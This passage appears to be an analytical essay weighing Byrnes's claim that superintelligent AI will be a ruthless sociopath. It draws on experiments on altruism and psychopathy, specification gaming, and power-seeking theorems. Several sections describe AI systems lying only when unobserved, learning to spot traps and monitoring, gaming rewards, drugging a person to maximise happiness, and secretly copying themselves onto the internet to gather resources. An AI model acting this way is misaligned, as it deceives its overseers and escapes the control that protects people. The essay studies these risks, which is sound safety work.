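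The reader answered that he had never denied that people care intrinsically about others. He thought this concern was too weak to do much against other incentives, though in some places it was strong enough to help set up a system in which those incentives favour kindness. He also expected Alice to care because parental instincts are real, and said that many grown children decide not to look after their parents.

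The two views are compatible, because Alice's choice shows whether she has any concern for Beth but very little about how much. Suppose comforting Beth raises Beth's welfare by 30 and the effort lowers Alice's by 1. Alice will do it if her weight for Beth is above 1/30. In the lying example, a weight of 1/30 would lower the threshold for a gain of 10 only from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. So Byrnes could be right about what nearly every Alice would do, and the reader could be right that a modest temptation often outweighs such concern.

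The blizzard also removes only outside incentives. Alice will remember what she did, and she may believe that God is watching. An egoist could say that she comforts Beth to avoid feeling guilty, and might argue that every desire is like hunger because we really want the feeling of satisfaction. The entry on altruism gives the counterexample of a parent who gives up things he needs so that his young children may prosper long after he is dead. He will never know whether they do, so it is hard to believe that he wants the feeling of seeing them succeed. This example makes egoism less plausible as a theory of all desire, but it does not show why Alice comforts Beth.

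### Looking for concern

We can't arrange a blizzard for every system we want to test. Suppose half of a batch of AI systems are indifferent to others (λ = 0) and the other half have a λ of 1. We give each system a thousand chances to tell the original lie, and each knows we would detect it nine times in ten. Every system tells the truth every time. Since both kinds behave identically, the probability that any given system is indifferent is still one half.

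Sen saw a similar difficulty in economics. If we define a person's utility by what he chooses, a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist both appear to maximise their own utility. Sen concluded that evidence of commitment has to come partly from introspection and discussion. Discussion helps less with an AI that might gain by seeming kind, because it could lie about its motives.

A test in which the system believes that nobody is watching is more informative. At a detection chance of 5 per cent, the indifferent systems would lie and those with a λ of 1 would not. But the system's choice depends on the chance of detection it believes in. If an indifferent system thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the situation is staged, and that we would detect any lie told in a staged one, it will tell the truth. Byrnes expects a smart enough AI to ask itself what people would be looking for,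 and to behave that way whenever they might be watching. We would learn more from a lie than from the truth here, because a lie would rule out any λ of a third or more, provided we were right about the gain and the system understood the harm.

Chances to lie unobserved may also be rare. If one occasion in a thousand offers such a chance, an audit of 100 random occasions will miss them all about 90 per cent of the time. We would need to check about 3,000 occasions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

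Changing the harm a lie does, while keeping everything else the same, can help to separate concern from caution. The detection chance at which a system stops lying is not enough on its own, because a threshold of 8 per cent could mean either a λ of 0.2 or an indifferent system that values the refund at 4 instead of 10. If the lie becomes harmless, the concerned system's threshold rises from 8 to 20 per cent, and if the harm doubles to 60, it stops lying altogether. The indifferent system's threshold stays at 8 per cent in both cases. This works only if the system believes the harm is real and does not expect greater harm to bring more complaints. The test also cannot measure concern in a system that refuses all lies on principle, and a result for customers may not hold for other people or for much larger gains.

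One of Byrnes's readers was hopeful about methods like these, arguing that people read one another well. He said he would lose his close friends if he only pretended to care about them, partly because keeping up two stories takes so much mental effort. He thought overseers of an AI would have an easier job because they could see everything it did, run experiments on it and look inside it. Byrnes replied that keeping up two stories is easy, and that we do it when we discuss the plot of a television series and then the actors. He thought lying is tiring because most of us are not sociopaths and find it emotionally draining.

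Looking inside the system could in principle show whether its politeness is only a performance. But the indifferent software also represents the customer's distress, because it needs to predict complaints. As with the test for an internal search, researchers would have to intervene. They would raise the system's estimate of the harm, leave its estimate of the chance of being caught unchanged, and see whether it became less willing to lie. In a large network, the two estimates may be hard to find and harder to change separately. A system that is honest out of commitment might not respond either, since its honesty never depended on the harm.

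Byrnes accepts that this kind of inspection, known as interpretability, could be an important qualification to his argument, but he doubts it would rescue us. If it revealed that an AI was scheming, developers could delete the system and train another in the same way, but he expects the new one to scheme too. If they instead used the warning signal to train the system further, they would teach it to hide its thoughts.

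## Can an agent maximise and care, or be callous without maximising?

A strict maximiser's utility function can include other people's welfare or leave it out, and an agent that falls short of maximising can likewise care about people or not. This gives four kinds of agent:

| | Cares about others | Does not care about others |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximises** | an ideal utilitarian | a paperclip maximiser |
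| **Does not maximise** | an ordinary kind person | an impulsive, callous person |

The ideal utilitarian gives everyone's welfare the same weight as its own and always takes the action with the highest expected total. The paperclip maximiser always takes the action that it expects to produce the most paperclips, and gives welfare no weight. An ordinary kind person wants her friends to be happy but forgets their birthdays, and she gives to whichever charity put a leaflet through her door. An impulsive, callous person snatches a handbag outside a police station without thinking about the police or minding that he hurts the owner.

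No real agent belongs in the top row, but some come closer than others in how consistent their preferences are and how well they get what they want. Experimenters have studied both qualities in people.

### Generosity that fits a utility function

People in economic experiments often give money to strangers, which some economists are tempted to call irrational. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether a utility function could fit such generosity. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. The number of tokens and the points each token was worth to each person varied between decisions. Most students made eight decisions and 34 made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid ten cents a point for it.

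Two of the decisions involved 40 tokens. In one, each token was worth 3 points to the student who kept it and 1 point to the other person. In the other, the values were reversed. Three simple ways of choosing give these results, with the giver's points first:

| What the giver does | Worth 3 if kept, 1 if passed | Worth 1 if kept, 3 if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 120 and 0 | 40 and 0 |
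| Makes the points equal | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Makes the total as large as possible | 120 and 0 | 0 and 120 |

A different utility function fits each row. The first giver maximises her own points, so her weight on the other person's welfare (λ) is 0. The second maximises the smaller of the two amounts, like the clinic that looked after whichever group did worse. The third maximises the sum of the two amounts, so her λ is 1.

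A giver might pass every token in the first decision and keep every token in the second, leaving herself and the other person with 0 and 40 points, then 40 and 0. In the first decision she could have kept 14 tokens, for 42 and 26, which is better for both people than the 40 and 0 she chose later. In the second she could have had 26 and 42, which is better for both than the 0 and 40 she chose earlier. No utility function that rises with both people's points fits her choices. If the experimenters pay one of the two decisions at random, each person can expect 20 points, whereas with the opposite choices each could have expected 60.

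Few students behaved like this. Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency conditions, but a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations for 14 of them. Only three, or 1.7 per cent of all the students, had violations that Andreoni and Miller counted as serious. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated students who chose at random broke the conditions over eight decisions, and 95 per cent did over eleven.

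Forty students always kept everything, which guarantees consistent choices. Of the other 136 students, 133 also had no serious violations of consistency. Twenty-five of the 136 always made the points equal, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The rest followed none of the three patterns exactly.

As we saw earlier, any behaviour fits some utility function if the function can depend on everything that happens. The functions here depend only on two sums of money, so the students could easily have failed the test. The fitted functions also gave rough predictions for other experiments. In one of Andreoni and Miller's earlier studies, people had cooperated about 20 per cent of the time in a game where cheating paid better, and the functions implied a rate between 6 and 22 per cent.

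The students could pass without maximising anything in their heads. Because they had to divide the tokens somehow, the experiment could not reveal pairs of options they were unable to rank. It also did not test their preferences between gambles. But it does show that people can give money away as consistently as others keep it.

Some students were consistent in their spite. The 34 who made eleven decisions also faced fixed, unequal divisions of points and chose what each point would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Eight of them lowered the value when the other person was ahead, giving up their own money to reduce the other's winnings. Andreoni and Miller could fit orderly preferences to four of the eight.

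### Callous people who miss their own goals

The lower right cell of the table resembles psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, manipulativeness, and impulsivity. Psychologists usually diagnose it with an interview called the Psychopathy Checklist.

Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, used the checklist to sort 60 male prisoners into groups. The prisoners then did a computer task in which they had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. In one version, they could win money by responding correctly and lose it by responding at the wrong time, and the psychopathic prisoners made more wrong responses than the others. In the other version, they could only lose money, and the psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others. So they could learn to avoid a penalty, but did it less well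 when they were also pursuing a reward. Indifference to other people doesn't explain why they lost money that they presumably wanted to keep.

Later results are less clear. *Autonomic responsivity during passive avoidance in incarcerated psychopaths* found that psychopathic prisoners had a lower heart rate after punishment but learned to avoid punishment as well as other prisoners did. Epstein, Poythress and Brandon, in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, found that offenders with more psychopathic traits made more passive-avoidance errors, but differences in intelligence confounded the relationship. Gillespie, Lee and colleagues pooled studies of people's ability to stop themselves responding and found only a small deficit linked to psychopathy.

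A larger meta-analysis, *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024), combined 50 studies with 5,694 participants. Psychopathic people were worse on average at planning and at inhibiting responses. But these deficits were associated mainly with the impulsive and antisocial traits, and less with the callous and manipulative ones. Byrnes's ruthless sociopath must be callous but need not be impulsive, so most of this evidence of incompetence may not apply to it.

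*Economic decision-making in psychopathy*, by Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman, reports results from two bargaining games. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone who wants only money should give nothing in the first game and accept any offer above zero in the second. Compared with 22 people without psychopathy, six psychopathic people with low anxiety gave less as dictators but also rejected more unfair offers, forfeiting money they could have had.

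Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, and other researchers have found that people with psychopathic traits react less to unfairness and take the money. Rejecting an unfair offer may also serve a goal other than money, such as revenge. It could also earn the person more money in the long run if others learn to make better offers. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026) raises a similar possibility for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do badly if both cheat.

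### Did callous players earn more?

Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, reported that callousness brought higher rewards. They compared 24 psychopathic patients from high-security hospitals with 24 men from the general population. Each man played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma about a water shortage. If he and his neighbour each collected only their own ration, both got 5 litres. If he took the neighbour's ration too, he got 8 litres and the neighbour got none. If both tried to take the other's ration, they got 1 litre each.

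The neighbour was a computer program that cheated only after the player had cheated twice in a row, and went back to cooperating when the player did. A player who never cheated would get 200 litres. One who always cheated would get 8 litres in each of the first two rounds and 1 litre in each of the other 38, or 54 in total. The best strategy was to cheat every other round and also in the last, which would yield 263 litres.

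Noll, Endrass and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, repeated the experiment with 28 bank traders and compared all three groups:

| | Traders | Psychopathic patients | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated at least once | 22 of 28 | 10 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Player's average gain (litres) | 201.9 | 204.9 | 200.2 |
| Neighbour's average gain (litres) | 148.2 | 181.2 | 199.2 |

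The patients took a lot of water from the neighbour but gained little themselves. The best strategy would have earned them 63 litres more than constant cooperation, but on average they earned only about 5 litres more. Across all three groups, the differences in players' own gains narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), but the differences in how far players came out ahead of the neighbour were clearly significant.

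The traders cheated most but gained slightly less than the patients, and one trader ended up with only 105 litres. Noll and colleagues concluded that the traders were more prone than the patients to strategies that badly hurt the other player without maximising their own total. Yet the traders scored lower than the patients on a questionnaire measure of coldheartedness. Cheating in this game is therefore a poor guide to whether someone lacks concern for others. Taking a computer program's water harms nobody, and many traders may just have wanted to win. They had also heard the first experiment's results before playing, and they received no payment.

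Evidence from similar games with offenders is limited. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* screened 807 studies and found 16 that met its criteria. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 prisoners, found no link between psychopathy and choices in several economic games, but it was too small to rule one out. Other researchers pooled results from many samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less, but that whether they earn more depends on the game.

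### Why prisoners are a poor model for AI

People with psychopathy show that a callous agent need not be good at getting what it wants. They don't show that a callous AI will probably be incompetent, partly because of how psychopathy is diagnosed. People score points on the Psychopathy Checklist for an impulsive, antisocial way of life as well as for callousness, so high scorers will tend to be impulsive even if callousness doesn't cause impulsiveness.

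Studying prisoners can make callous people seem more impulsive than they are. Suppose that 100 people in a town are callous and that 20 of them are impulsive, the same proportion as among everyone else. The police catch half of the impulsive ones but only 5 per cent of the 80 careful ones. The prison then holds 10 impulsive callous people and 4 careful ones. About 70 per cent of the callous prisoners are impulsive, compared with 20 per cent of the callous people in the town.

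The patients were also less extreme than Byrnes's sociopath, at least in this game. Fourteen of the 24 never took the neighbour's water, although taking it occasionally would have benefited them. Whatever causes psychopathy in people, such as an unusual response to punishment, may be absent from an AI that lacks concern because its developers never gave it any.

Psychopathy may be more informative about the difference between understanding morality and caring about people. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only 0.16 with unusual answers on tests of moral decision-making and 0.10 on tests of moral reasoning. The larger correlation means psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers. If people can give ordinary moral answers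 while caring little about others, an AI's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence that it cares.

### Two senses of "ruthless"

We may call someone ruthless because he has no concern for others, or because he accepts no limits on what he will do to get a result. These traits often go together, but a person can have one without the other.

Suppose an AI runs a vaccination campaign for ten million people. For every million people vaccinated, the vaccine prevents 100 deaths and causes one. If the AI admits the risk, half of the people will refuse the vaccine, and the campaign will save a net 495 lives. If it hides the risk, everyone will accept the vaccine, and the campaign will save a net 990. Assume nobody would find out and the lie does no other harm.

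An AI that maximises welfare hides a vaccine's risk of one death per million. An AI that wants only to vaccinate as many people as possible, and doesn't care whether they live, hides it too. Both are ruthless about means. Now suppose both AIs learn from new data that the vaccine causes 200 deaths per million. The first stops the campaign because it cares about the people, while the second hides the new data as well.

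A third AI, which never lies, would admit the risk in both cases. It might do so without caring about anyone, like the delivery software that obeyed a ban on lying. In the first case its honesty would lead to 495 more deaths, so accepting limits on means does not always produce better results for the people affected.

The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues found a similar separation in human psychology between willingness to harm some people for the greater good and impartial benevolence towards everyone. Someone who would kill one stranger to save five may care deeply about the five, or may just be less troubled than most people by killing the one.

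Byrnes's definition covers both senses, since his ruthless sociopath is indifferent to people's welfare and also to norms and virtues. But one of his examples fits the second sense better. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that a powerful search turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and that this suggests forcibly drugging the person. The machine in this example still aims to make the person happy, but it accepts no limits on how it does so.

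Byrnes could reply that a person drugged against his will is not well off, so the machine's goal is a feeling and not the person's welfare. Whether the machine counts as caring then depends on how much of his welfare its goal leaves out. But showing that search removes limits on means doesn't show that it removes concern, and Byrnes has to show both to conclude that the machine would be a ruthless sociopath.

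### The benevolent maximiser

Byrnes writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that "ruthless consequentialism isn't always bad". He is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, and would in principle even be happy for one to rule the universe if it created an excellent future for everyone. But he thinks attempting this would be extremely dangerous, partly because someone might have to define such a future without leaving loopholes.

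Even a definition of welfare with no loopholes might lead to a result most people would reject. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay, argues this about total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs can have experiences and get more pleasure than humans from the same resources, a maximiser of total wellbeing would give the resources to AIs. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into wellbeing this efficiently a utility monster.

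Suppose there are 100 units of electricity to share. Humans get 1 unit of wellbeing from each, and sentient AIs get 10. Giving everything to the AIs produces 1,000 units of wellbeing. The essay describes a compromise from a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which humans keep 0.01 per cent of resources. Here that would lower the total to 999.91, so a strict maximiser would refuse the compromise. An agent content with 99.9 per cent of the maximum could accept it.

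The maximiser gives the humans' welfare the same weight as anyone else's and counts each death as a loss, so it is not indifferent to them. It lets people die because it finds a larger gain elsewhere, which makes it ruthless only in the second sense.

A utilitarian could object to the numbers, since people need only modest resources to survive and those resources may produce far more wellbeing than they would add to an AI's pleasure. In that case, a maximiser would keep the humans alive. It might also reject the exchange if it doubted that AIs have experiences. Under either reply, however, a maximiser would protect people only if it expected that to produce more wellbeing than the exchange.

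The essay is mainly a polemic against the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, but its argument about maximisers does not depend on what those employees believe. AI Frontiers proposes weighting each person's wellbeing by how closely connected we are to them. An AI with close ties to humans would then give them more weight than it gave distant AIs. But weights alone do not limit what an agent may do, so an AI that maximised the weighted sum could still sacrifice strangers to benefit people close to it.

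### Logical and statistical independence

Maximising and caring are logically independent if caring means giving others' welfare a positive weight, because an agent can give it any weight whether or not it maximises. Some people mean more by caring, and would say that a friend who would kill you to save two strangers does not really care about you. An agent that maximises total welfare cannot care in that sense. But an agent that maximises a function that also counts how it treats people could refuse to kill you, so maximising can be compatible with even this stricter kind of care.

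Two properties can be logically independent and still go together in practice. A car's speed does not determine its colour, but if the only factory that makes fast cars paints them red, every fast car will be red. Maximising and caring are statistically independent in a population of agents only if knowing how well an agent maximises does not help us predict whether it cares. Whether this condition holds can vary between populations.

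Nearly all of Andreoni and Miller's students were consistent, so they varied too little to show whether consistency is related to generosity, even in humans. The studies of psychopathy suggest that callous people are somewhat worse planners on average, but much of that may come from impulsivity, which is part of the diagnosis. Intelligence is not obviously related to caring either. In the water game, the patients and the men from the general population had almost the same average verbal IQ, at 102.2 and 102.5. One of Byrnes's readers saw "only a vague and arguable tendency for smarter people to be nicer", and suspected that most people would expect the opposite.

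These figures don't carry over to AI, because which combinations exist will depend on how developers build and train their systems. Byrnes expects every ASI to be a ruthless consequentialist unless someone finds a way to prevent it, which would leave the upper left cell of the table empty. But he also says, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, that a workable way to make a powerful consequentialist that is not ruthless "probably exists". His main evidence is that humans pursue outcomes well enough to build a civilisation and mostly care about one another, though he acknowledges that this might depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

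## Why might a search for outcomes produce indifference by default?

Byrnes accepts that a powerful AI could in principle care about people, so he has to explain why he expects ASI not to. He builds on his claim, described earlier, that only search or imitation could make an AI so capable. In steps, the argument of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* is:

1. Random actions would almost never produce an innovative company or a new scientific paradigm, so something must explain how an AI that produces them finds the right actions.
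2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, or it imitates skilled humans.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so an ASI has to rely on search.
4. A search uses any means that serve its objective. Other people's welfare has no weight unless the objective or the training puts it there.
5. Nobody yet knows how to put it there reliably.
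6. So an ASI will be a ruthless sociopath unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. The earlier steps lead only to an AI that is very good at finding effective actions, and step 4 connects this skill to indifference. In the formula G + λW, the weight λ on other people's welfare is zero unless somebody supplies one, and a better search does not raise it. Byrnes does not claim here that intelligence destroys concern. But developers will want to supply a weight, so he also needs step 5.

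In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes imagines watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds. He will join the queue if he wants ice cream, but seeing Ahmed there gives him no other reason to. He may also learn what Ahmed wants and feels, as a hunter learns what a deer wants. Most people, by contrast, feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or want to fit in with the people around him. Byrnes thinks these reactions come from innate drives, and that we wrongly expect them in any mind that understands other people.

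### How strong the search has to be

The search in Byrnes's example, which turns the goal of making a person happy into a reason to drug him, does not have to be perfect. Suppose an AI scores plans by the probability that a certain man will be happy next month. Cooking his dinners scores 60 per cent, finding him a better job 80 per cent, and drugging him 99 per cent. One plan in a thousand involves drugging him, and nothing else scores as high. If the AI considers plans at random and picks the best it has found, the chance that it picks a drugging plan depends on how many it considers:

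| Plans considered | Chance of choosing to drug him |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

An AI that considers 5,000 of a million possible plans has examined half a per cent of them. It is far from a strict maximiser, but it will almost certainly drug him. If the score also gives heavy weight to whether he consents, the same AI will reject the drugging plans, and a longer search will tend to find him a better job.

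Programs much simpler than an ASI already find plans their designers did not intend. Researchers call this specification gaming. One of Byrnes's examples is PlayFun, a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A skilled player would not have needed to pause, so the program found this loophole without being good at the game.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes another case, in which Jan Leike and colleagues rewarded a simulated agent for keeping down the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering them.

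Both programs show that a modest search can exploit a gap between what designers reward and what they want. Neither shows callousness, because neither represented people.

Thorstad doubts that such gaps will be catastrophic in advanced systems. He thinks they are easy to imagine if developers must write an AI's goal as a simple formula, but points out that language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

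Byrnes also thinks that today's chatbots are mostly nice, but he expects ASI to come from a different kind of system, one that would get its desires from a reward function written in code. Such a system might give the same answer as GPT-4o and still have different desires.

### Rewards for good behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that developers will fail if they try to supply the missing concern by rewarding an AI when it behaves well. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world, and not on what the AI is thinking. He counts almost every reward function in the technical literature as behaviorist.

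The trouble is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for lying and getting caught. Suppose an AI has 100 chances to lie. Each lie earns it 2 points if nobody notices and costs it 20 if someone does, and its overseers check 90 of the 100 occasions. Three policies would score:

- never lie: 0
- always lie: 10 × 2 − 90 × 20 = −1,780
- lie only when nobody checks: 10 × 2 = 20

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, so it favours an AI that lies only when nobody checks. Even if the overseers check 99 occasions, that AI still scores 2 points more than an honest one.

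This depends on whether the AI can tell when it is safe to lie. With these numbers, a lie raises the AI's score on average only if the chance of detection is below about 9 per cent. If the AI cannot find such occasions, or spends more than 20 points' worth of effort looking for them, honesty scores best. One of Byrnes's readers thought this might often be true in practice, but Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to work out when people are watching.

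Developers could also set traps, giving the AI what look like safe chances to misbehave and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes compares such an AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts would fail but did not stop him from wanting to be free. Byrnes thinks traps would similarly teach an AI to recognise traps.

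The comparison assumes part of what Byrnes has to show, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, whereas an AI in training might not start with any wish to break rules. Byrnes answers that the AI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and that no overseer will catch every breach, so some of its rule-breaking will bring rewards. The AI might then learn "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", even though "follow the rules" is simpler, because, as Byrnes notes, RL systems already learn exceptions like this one. In Pac-Man, for example, they can learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue.

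Byrnes concedes that his argument is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring policy. He also does not claim that every reward function would fail. He is looking for one that depends partly on an AI's thoughts, as he believes the human brain's reward function does.

### What an indifferent agent would want

An agent could be indifferent to people and leave them alone. To explain why it might harm them, writers on AI risk usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to survive, so that it can keep working towards it. The agent also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, because a future self that wanted something else would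 stop pursuing the original goal.

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that an actual ASI would lack concern.

Byrnes's example is an AI in a laboratory that secretly sends a copy of itself onto the internet. The copy gathers money and computing power and uses them to help the original, which would be useful for almost any goal. If the original's goal is to win video games, the copy can buy it more computing time. If the goal is to write a great scientific paper, the copy can run experiments or hire ghostwriters.

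Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to make this kind of reasoning precise. As Thorstad explains, they aimed to prove that "most" reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping one's options open. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among outcomes A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown, A, B and C. Shutdown gets the highest utility in 6 of them, so an agent that always takes the best outcome will stay on in the other 18.

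This result holds even if the agent chooses badly. Suppose it takes the best outcome 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent, the third-best 15 per cent and the worst 5 per cent. Shutdown occupies each rank in 6 of the 24 cases, so on average the agent shuts down a quarter of the time, as often as an agent that always takes the best outcome. An agent that always took the worst outcome would also shut down in a quarter of the cases.

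Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalised the result in 2022 from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices we can redirect by changing their goals. The erratic agent is retargetable because its favourite choice changes when we move the high utility from one outcome to another. A program that always shuts down on command isn't retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't change what it does.

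However, the count treats all 24 assignments of utilities as equally likely. Developers do not pick goals at random, and those who want an AI to accept shutdown will try to make shutdown rank high when they ask for it.

Philosophers have questioned other parts of the argument. Tarsney (2025) reports in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power is one of them. Thorstad objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And an agent that does seek some power may stop well short of taking it from all of humanity.

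We can express part of Thorstad's objection with the weight λ. Suppose seizing power would add 100 to an agent's own goal and take 1,000 from everyone else's welfare. The agent gains by its own standards if

100 − 1,000λ > 0,

which means that λ must be below 0.1. An agent with a λ of 1 would refuse, though it would accept if power added more than 1,000 to its goal. Thorstad calls these two dangers "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping". An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, but nobody need fear it. He thinks defenders of the argument have not shown that training will produce errors large enough to be catastrophic.

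Thorstad's example shows that instrumental convergence cannot replace step 4, because we need some other reason to think that an agent will lack the scruples that keep him out of the bank. The example does not show that a ruthless sociopath would leave power alone, because such an agent has none of those scruples.

Tarsney partly defends the idea that agents tend to seek power. He thinks the existing theorems assume too much about an agent's goals and surroundings, so he studies agents with randomly chosen utilities in a more general setting. Having more options is useful, but this only partly predicts what an agent will choose. An agent that can choose among A, B and C will do at least as well as one that can choose only between A and B, whatever it wants. But if one path leads to a choice between A and B and another to a choice between C and D, we cannot tell which path an agent will prefer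 without knowing its goals.

Tarsney proves that no convergent goal ranks all of an agent's options, so the tendency to seek power may predict little in many situations. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option the other paths offered, so almost any goal would favour reaching that position. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that capable agents must do so. The erratic agent suggests that at least some of the tendency would remain without that assumption.

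### Other routes to capability

Several of Byrnes's readers asked how he knew that search and imitation were the only ways to make an AI highly capable. He admitted that ordinary programming can also do impressive things but did not think it could produce ASI. If another approach looked promising, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is reasonable evidence about current methods but weaker evidence about future ones. Byrnes himself expects ASI to come from an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, though the human brain shows that something like it can exist.

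One reader proposed that an AI could think for a long time, write down good and harmless answers, and then train on them. Byrnes replied that it would also train on its mistakes and build further mistakes on them. If each new idea depends on the one before and is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 ideas has a 37 per cent chance of being error-free, and a chain of 500 has less than a 1 per cent chance. Checking the ideas would help, but Byrnes thinks a process that keeps whatever passes a check is already selecting by results.

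Another reader suggested joining a human-like model of the world to traditional planning software, in the hope that people could inspect the plans before the machine acted. In Byrnes's terms this would still be a search. Byrnes imagined a model with 10 million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections, in which a plan is a list of a few thousand concepts. He asked how anyone could tell from such a list whether the plan would kill 200 million people. The machine might also consult and revise its model 18,000 times an hour.

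### How far imitation can go

Byrnes does not expect imitation to make an AI ruthless, because most of the people it imitates are not. Bostrom similarly allowed that digital minds copied from human brains might inherit human motives. How reassuring this is depends on whether an AI can reach superintelligence through imitation alone.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that 99 per cent of the explanation for an LLM's competent behaviour lies in its imitation of human text. He illustrates this with partly invented chances that a model will produce a difficult proof:

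| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After RL based on people's or AIs' ratings | 1% |
| After RL on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

Learning to predict text multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, prediction accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. But the later training turns a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. The scale also does not measure any change in the model's motives.

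Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may already be making those motives worse. Suppose 90 of every 100 nice-looking answers come from patterns that would stay nice in any situation, and 10 come from patterns that would turn treacherous given the chance. Training that rewards niceness strengthens both equally, so the ratio stays at nine to one, whereas training that rewards success by any means could increase the treacherous share.

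To test whether imitation could produce an ASI, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks that LLMs as we know them could not make progress comparable to that of humans, who invented language, science and industry without an outside teacher.

One reader replied that a perfect imitator of humans would do whatever humans do, including inventing things, and that Byrnes was therefore describing bad imitation. Byrnes answered that LLMs are good at imitating what a person knows at a given moment, but not how the person learns. After reading the diaries of a thousand people who had spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, an LLM would know the subject and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doubts that it could then develop a field nobody had studied.

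The reader wondered whether competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by writing everything down. Byrnes asked him to imagine such people trying to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail because learning the existing ideas well enough to add to them takes much longer than an hour. A machine might absorb notes much faster than a person, but Byrnes argues that LLMs struggle with a large body of connected ideas when it appears only in the text they are given and was never in their training.

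If Byrnes is right, the LLMs in the box would have to keep retraining themselves on their own discoveries, a process called continual learning. The process would need a way to select which discoveries to keep. He argues that this selection would amount to an objective, and that with enough retraining on it, the niceness learned from human text would be "diluted away".

However, dilution alone might not remove a trait. A person can study mathematics for decades, judging each idea only by whether the proof works, and remain kind. Byrnes's account of people suggests that this is because their social instincts keep rewarding kindness throughout their lives. To stay kind, the LLMs in the box would need something else that kept rewarding kindness.

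### What the training makes an AI want

The reader who observed that a planner scores its own representation of the future also saw grounds for hope, because the planner could score futures by a concept such as loyalty or keeping promises. Any capable planner needs protection against plans that look good only because its model is wrong, and the same protection might keep its concept of loyalty from becoming distorted.

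Byrnes agrees that this kind of motive is possible. In *Foom & Doom 2* he writes that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend can apply all their intelligence to being one, without treating friendship as a rule to get around. But he questions how an AI would acquire such a motive and keep it. In the actor-critic systems he expects, the planner compares plans using the critic, which estimates future reward. If the rewards favour something other than loyalty, further learning shifts the critic's estimates towards what is rewarded.

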